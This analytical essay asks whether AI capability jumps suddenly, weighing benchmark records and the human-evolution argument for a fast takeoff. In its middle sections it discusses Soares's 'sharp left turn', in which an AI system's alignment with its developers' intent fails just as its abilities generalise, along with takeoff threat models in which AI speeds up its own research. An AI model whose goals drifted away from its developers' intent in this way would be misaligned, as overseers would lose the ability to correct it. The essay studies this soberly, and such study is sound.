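The family trees of published AI models differ from biological lineages in another way. Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg (2025) studied about 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, where developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one. Two models made from the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and its offspring. In asexual organisms, random mutation should make siblings less alike than parent and child, because siblings differ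 by two sets of mutations and a parent and child by only one. The likely explanation is that developers change their models in the same direction. However, the study compared the models' published descriptions and labels, not their weights or abilities.

Researchers could use such trees to run a version of the language test. If splitting brings change, a model with many forks in its ancestry should differ more from the original than a model of the same age with few forks. The test would suit fine-tuned models better than the leading ones, because a developer that trains a model from new random weights starts a new tree, even when it reuses most of the old method.

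Designers also have some foresight. A developer can keep working on a method that performs poorly at first if small experiments suggest that it will do better with more computation, whereas natural selection cannot preserve a harmful mutation for its future benefits. Foresight makes it easier to get through worse intermediate designs to better ones, but developers may still fail because their forecasts can be wrong.

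### The time scale of the steps

At the scale of single releases, AI progress comes in steps because developers release models one at a time. If a company's internal models improve steadily by 14 points a year and it releases one every four months, each release will score nearly 5 points higher than the last. As with the fossil layers in the earlier example, the change between releases may be gradual, but outsiders see only the result.

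A single developer's scores can also rise by much more than the field's record. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 on 28 May 2026, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 12 days later. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 161.7, so the record rose by less than one point. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, up from 157 in early September for a model from Gemini Flash, Google's line of smaller and faster models. Gemini 4 Argon did not raise the record.

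Estimates for single developers can show large jumps. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the rise in Anthropic's index between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview into the length of task that a model completes half the time. By this estimate, the length rose from about 12 hours of human work to 87. The 87-hour figure was extrapolated from other tests, not measured on tasks of that length.

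Over months, the record for the whole field has risen in very even steps. For the 13 models that set records from September 2024 to June 2026, the breakthroughness measure from BIG-Bench (the total rise divided by a typical step) is 11.9, and it would be 12 if every step had been the same size. The measure ignores the time between models, and a series of records can only go up, but a single dominant leap would have produced a much higher number.

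On a scale of years, the clearest break in the AI record came in 2024, when the pace of progress roughly doubled. This fits only half of the punctuated pattern, because the AI record lacks the periods of near-constancy seen in the bacteria's cell size and the fossil species. The index was already rising by 6 to 8 points a year before the break, and progress became faster afterwards instead of stopping.

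An average across many tests could still hide punctuated change in particular abilities, which may stay near zero for years and then rise within a few releases. Individual tests can also create false plateaus, because a model that already answers almost every question can't score much higher. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to assess. For general capability, however, the record from 2023 to 2026 shows uneven but continuous progress with one marked change of pace, not long periods of stability broken by bursts.

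## The argument from human evolution to a sudden jump in AI

AI has improved quickly in recent years, but it has not made a leap as large as the one that separates humans from other animals. Some AI researchers expect such a leap, and the best-known argument for it comes from human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, roughly 1% of the time since animals first had brains. In that time, humans developed the technology to land on the Moon, while chimpanzees still use simple tools such as stones for cracking nuts.

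The argument is that human ability rose very fast on evolution's time scale through a small biological change, and that this happened because of a general feature of searching for intelligence, not something peculiar to apes. On this view, training an AI system is a search of the same kind, so AI ability may also jump.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have defended different versions of this argument. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from the steady pace of human evolution. He sees no sign that each improvement to our ancestors' brains took ten times as long as the one before, even though natural selection is blind and inefficient. He argues that an AI system that could redesign itself would apply its growing ability to the same problem, so each improvement would speed up the next. He compares this to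 a pile of uranium in which each atom that splits causes k others to split on average. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out after about 1/(1 − k) splits. If k is above 1, it keeps growing until something stops it. This version assumes only steady progress in human evolution and a feedback loop that evolution lacked, so it doesn't depend on a jump in human evolution.

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), relies on the jump itself. He predicts that an AI system will at some point begin to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering. He notes that humans reached the Moon without generations of "killing off the least-successful rocket engineers". He thinks abilities carry over to new fields in this way because the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking can be learned from many different tasks. He also predicts that the system's alignment,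 its tendency to do what its developers intend, will fail at the same moment, and he calls the combination a "sharp left turn". It doesn't require self-improvement, since humans outdid other animals without redesigning their own brains.

### Genes, brains and tools

Whether the biological change was small depends on which relatives we compare ourselves with. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single DNA letters, around 1% of the total, and about half of these changes arose in the human lineage. Most of them probably have no effect, and biologists don't know how many of the others matter for thinking. The difference from our extinct relatives is much smaller. Nearly all living people share roughly 100 protein changes and about 30,000 other DNA changes that are absent from the sequenced Neanderthal and Denisovan genomes.

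Fossils show that the human traits arose at different times. Our ancestors walked upright more than three million years ago, when their brains were still about the size of a chimpanzee's. They made stone tools at least 2.5 million years ago, and most of the growth in brain size came after that. The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. Like bird flight, this apparently single innovation was a series of changes spread over millions of years.

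Yudkowsky argues that better brain design mattered more than size. The human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so he thinks humans would have evolved much sooner if a larger brain had been enough. But the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and a large head makes birth dangerous. Brains may have grown slowly for those reasons, however much design mattered.

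He also argues that extra thinking must have remained valuable, because otherwise a more efficient brain would have shrunk and done the same work with less energy. This is reasonable evidence against steeply diminishing returns. But brains could also have grown because energy became easier to obtain, for example when cooking made food more digestible.

The fast rise and the biological change also happened at different times. Soares measures the human advantage by how fast and how high our machines can travel and how much cargo they can carry. People overtook birds on those measures only in the past 250 years. Human genes hardly changed in that period, and the immediate cause of the rise was accumulated knowledge.

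That does not let us say what percentage of the human advantage is due to culture, because culture and biology act more like factors in a product than parts of a sum. As Yudkowsky points out, chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. Chimpanzees do have customs. *Chimpanzee material culture* reports that different communities use different sets of tools, and that the gap between chimpanzees and human foragers is "surprisingly narrow" in the technology of getting food. Humans added the ability to keep building on what earlier generations knew.

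### What evolution was selecting for

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered an explanation of the human jump that does not apply to AI. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for their potential to produce technology. A small change might have made them much better at science or at accumulating culture while doing little for the individuals that carried it, and evolution cannot favour a skill because it will help distant descendants. Once conditions changed and the skill began to help its carriers, it could improve very quickly.

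Christiano's general rule is that progress tends to be gradual on the measure a process optimises but can be abrupt on others. AI developers optimise for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, though possibly very fast. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

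Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, points out that this reply depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture. The second is that AI developers won't overlook simple, powerful changes. He gave the first a rough probability of 50% and the second 30%, so the chance that both hold is about 15% if they are independent. He doubts the second because researchers have overlooked such changes before, as when they neglected neural networks for years after an influential critique by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert.

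Ngo also doubts that developers always optimise for what they want. They may train a system on whatever is easy to measure and hope that other skills follow, as happened with GPT-3. Under Christiano's own rule, those other skills could then jump. This objection is strong for pretraining, which rewards only predicting text. It is weaker for the released product, because developers now test many abilities and work on the weak ones, so they are less likely to overlook a valuable skill for long.

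Yudkowsky gave a different answer when he discussed the essay with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He agreed that the curve should look somewhat different when people aim for general ability, but he thought human evolution was still evidence about which designs are possible. Selection for making hand axes and outwitting other people produced brains that could also build nuclear plants. So a modest change to an ape brain must be able to give it abilities in many fields at once, whichever abilities were selected for. This is a good argument that such designs exist, but we can't infer much from it about whether AI developers will reach one suddenly or first build many systems that are nearly as general.

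### Learning lost at death

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human jump to culture, which let humans pass some of what they learned to the next generation. Other animals also learn throughout their lives, but most of that learning is lost when they die, and only their genes carry information forward.

Pope estimates how much was being lost. If a brain makes two small updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion per generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The estimate assumes that one update to a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection. Nobody has measured this, but even if the estimate is wrong by a large factor, culture would still be much faster.

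Pope thinks AI training has no comparable waste. Developers use most of their computing power on one large run instead of on millions of short-lived learners. They start each new model from scratch, but each also uses far more computation than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest one. Recovering everything the earlier models learned would therefore bring a modest improvement rather than one by a factor of thousands.

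Jan Kulveit, in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, objects that animals already had ways to pass on what they learned, including teaching and imitation. About 10% of the neurons in some areas of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. (Monkeys are generally poor imitators, so these neurons alone don't prove that they passed on much information.) Kulveit asks why animals made so little use of these ways to preserve knowledge after death if they were available and so valuable. He suggests that culture may instead have been a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread and compete, and that it may have needed a particular trigger such as symbolic language.

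Pope answered that animal traditions are saturated, meaning that they give each generation a fixed advantage but do not keep growing. A simple model shows how both can be right. In it, each generation discovers one skill unaided and passes on a share p of all the skills it knows. The stock of skills levels off at 1/(1 − p), the same formula as for the uranium. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on this effect, in which raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length of a chain of learners. The last column adds feedback, with every 50 known skills leading to one more discovery per generation.

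| Share of skills passed on | Level at which the stock settles | Level with the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 skills | 2.1 skills |
| 90% | 10 skills | 12.5 skills |
| 95% | 20 skills | 33 skills |
| 99% | 100 skills | No limit |

A small improvement in copying, from 95% to 99%, turns a fixed stock of traditions into one that grows without limit. This applies the threshold account to a whole species, and explains how a modest biological change could have had an enormous effect without a sudden jump in the ability of individual brains. It also explains a delay between the change and its effect, because the stock at first grows by little more than one skill per generation. Even later it grows by only about 1% per generation, doubling roughly every 1,700 years.

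The model supports Pope's account of the cause, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump in AI. Feedback can cross a threshold in any system whose results help produce further results, including research.

### How much the human case should change a forecast

Pope concludes that if culture explains the human jump and AI has no equivalent bottleneck, forecasters should not use evolution as evidence about AI at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, calls this an overstatement. He argues that if human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, people would reasonably take that as a sign that AI would develop gradually, so the jump that did happen must be some evidence against gradual development.

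Pope replied that an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Soares supposes that a jump would have been very unlikely without some general factor that makes intelligence increase suddenly. Pope thinks culture would have produced the jump with or without that factor, so the jump is not evidence for or against it. Pope considers Mowshowitz's world of slow, steady growth nearly impossible, and said that seeing it would overturn most of what he believes about learning.

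Suppose a forecaster gives the general factor a 20% chance of existing and thinks it would have made the human jump certain. If the jump had only a 1% chance of happening without the factor, observing it should raise the forecaster's estimate to 96%. If culture would certainly have caused the jump anyway, the estimate should stay at 20%. A forecaster who gives the cultural explanation a 70% chance of being right, and otherwise agrees with Soares, should move to 26%.

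The human case is therefore evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but weak evidence for anyone who finds the cultural explanation fairly convincing. Kulveit's doubts matter because lower confidence in that explanation raises the estimate, to 33% at 50% confidence and to 55% at 20% confidence.

### AI systems that build on their own results

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes accepts much of Pope's criticism and agrees that evolution is too different from AI training to teach detailed lessons. He instead imagines a designer called Ev who built the human brain, with its drives and its way of learning, and tested it in Africa 100,000 years ago. Ev then left and came back today. She had not changed the design, but she would find video games, contraceptives and weight-loss drugs, none of which she had planned for.

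In Byrnes's account, people did this by generating ideas, selecting the ones that worked and building on them without limit. He thinks the change was ongoing rather than a one-time step from no science to some science, because Ev would be even more surprised if she returned after another 100,000 years. In early 2025 he thought that released AI systems largely lacked this combination of abilities and that later ones would have it. He expected the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. The story is a good reason to expect surprises from a system that keeps learning without supervision. It is weaker evidence that the change would be fast, because Ev was away for 100,000 years.

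Reasoning models now provide a partial test. Their reinforcement learning comes close to Byrnes's combination wherever a computer can check the answer, because the updated weights preserve what worked. When Byrnes raised the possibility in 2023, Pope replied that such learning works only to the extent that the learner can tell good results from bad ones, which is easy in chess and mathematical proof but hard in most other fields.

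Both predictions have held up fairly well. Progress sped up after reasoning models arrived, at least on tests of mathematics and programming. Training models on their own attempts therefore seems to have mattered, as Byrnes expected. But most of the gain came from a faster rate of improvement rather than an initial jump. This does not look like the sudden spread into every field that Soares described, though one could still come later.

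AI's contribution to AI research is more directly relevant to the argument. Pope named it in 2023 as one of two ways a fast takeoff could still happen. The other was AI systems gathering their own training data. He expected either to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, because neither would release a learning process thousands of times faster than the one before. Mowshowitz thought both closely resembled humans teaching other humans. He argued that many fast copies of a system as good as a human researcher could speed up research by orders of magnitude.

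METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly through AI's own help, which confirms that the feedback exists. A doubling is far short of a speedup by orders of magnitude, but the systems involved still work alongside human researchers. The estimate doesn't show whether the feedback can sustain itself, which depends on whether each advance helps research more than the next problem slows it down. Yudkowsky's claim that evolution met no steep rise in difficulty is relevant, but he accepts that difficulty almost certainly follows different curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers.

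Current AI systems may also have a bottleneck similar to the one Pope described. Kulveit observes that a user can teach GPT-4 something new, but the lesson does not carry over to the next conversation. Copies of a deployed model solve problems for a vast number of people, and most of what they work out is lost unless developers train on it. The gain from keeping it is hard to estimate. Much of it repeats what the model had already learned, and developers can already train new models on the best output of old ones. If deployed models learn a great deal that training does not capture, a reliable way to retain it would be AI's closest equivalent to culture.

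### One success after a long delay

Cumulative culture is a key innovation in the ecological sense, since it let one species live almost anywhere on land. But it happened only once, so it has the same weakness as the snake example when used as evidence of what intelligence usually does. People also single out the human lineage because it succeeded. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, made complex tools and used fire, but died out.

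The economist Robin Hanson tried to avoid relying on a single case by treating the arrival of humans as one of several sudden rises in growth. Yudkowsky quotes his list of four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Hanson inferred in 2008 that after the next transition the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. But the four cases are not independent, since each built on the one before, and Hanson chose them because growth sped up. Yudkowsky objects that other forecasters choose different comparisons and reach different answers with equal confidence.

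Observer selection also biases the evidence. On planets where intelligence never evolved, nobody is there to notice, so we can infer little from its appearance on Earth about how hard it is to produce. This bias cannot explain why intelligence rose quickly, however, because a species that developed slowly would also eventually ask about its origins.

The delay before farming is more informative. For about the first 96% of *Homo sapiens*' history, nobody farmed. Then, within several thousand years, people in at least six regions took up farming independently. The populations of the Americas and Eurasia had separated before this began, so they probably already shared the necessary abilities. A change in surroundings, such as the warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age, explains the timing better than a new mutation does. Nearly the whole biological innovation was in place 100,000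 years ago, when almost none of its later effects had appeared.

Human evolution shows that a blind search can produce a learner whose later progress no longer depends on the search, and that the effects can be enormous. But it is weak evidence about how likely or how sudden the same change would be in AI, so it doesn't justify expecting AI to jump because humans did. The argument supports only a conditional claim, that progress can speed up sharply when learners begin to keep knowledge they used to lose, or when each advance starts to produce more than one further advance. Researchers can look for both conditions in AI directly by measuring how much of what deployed models work out reaches their successors and how much each gain in ability speeds up the research behind the next.
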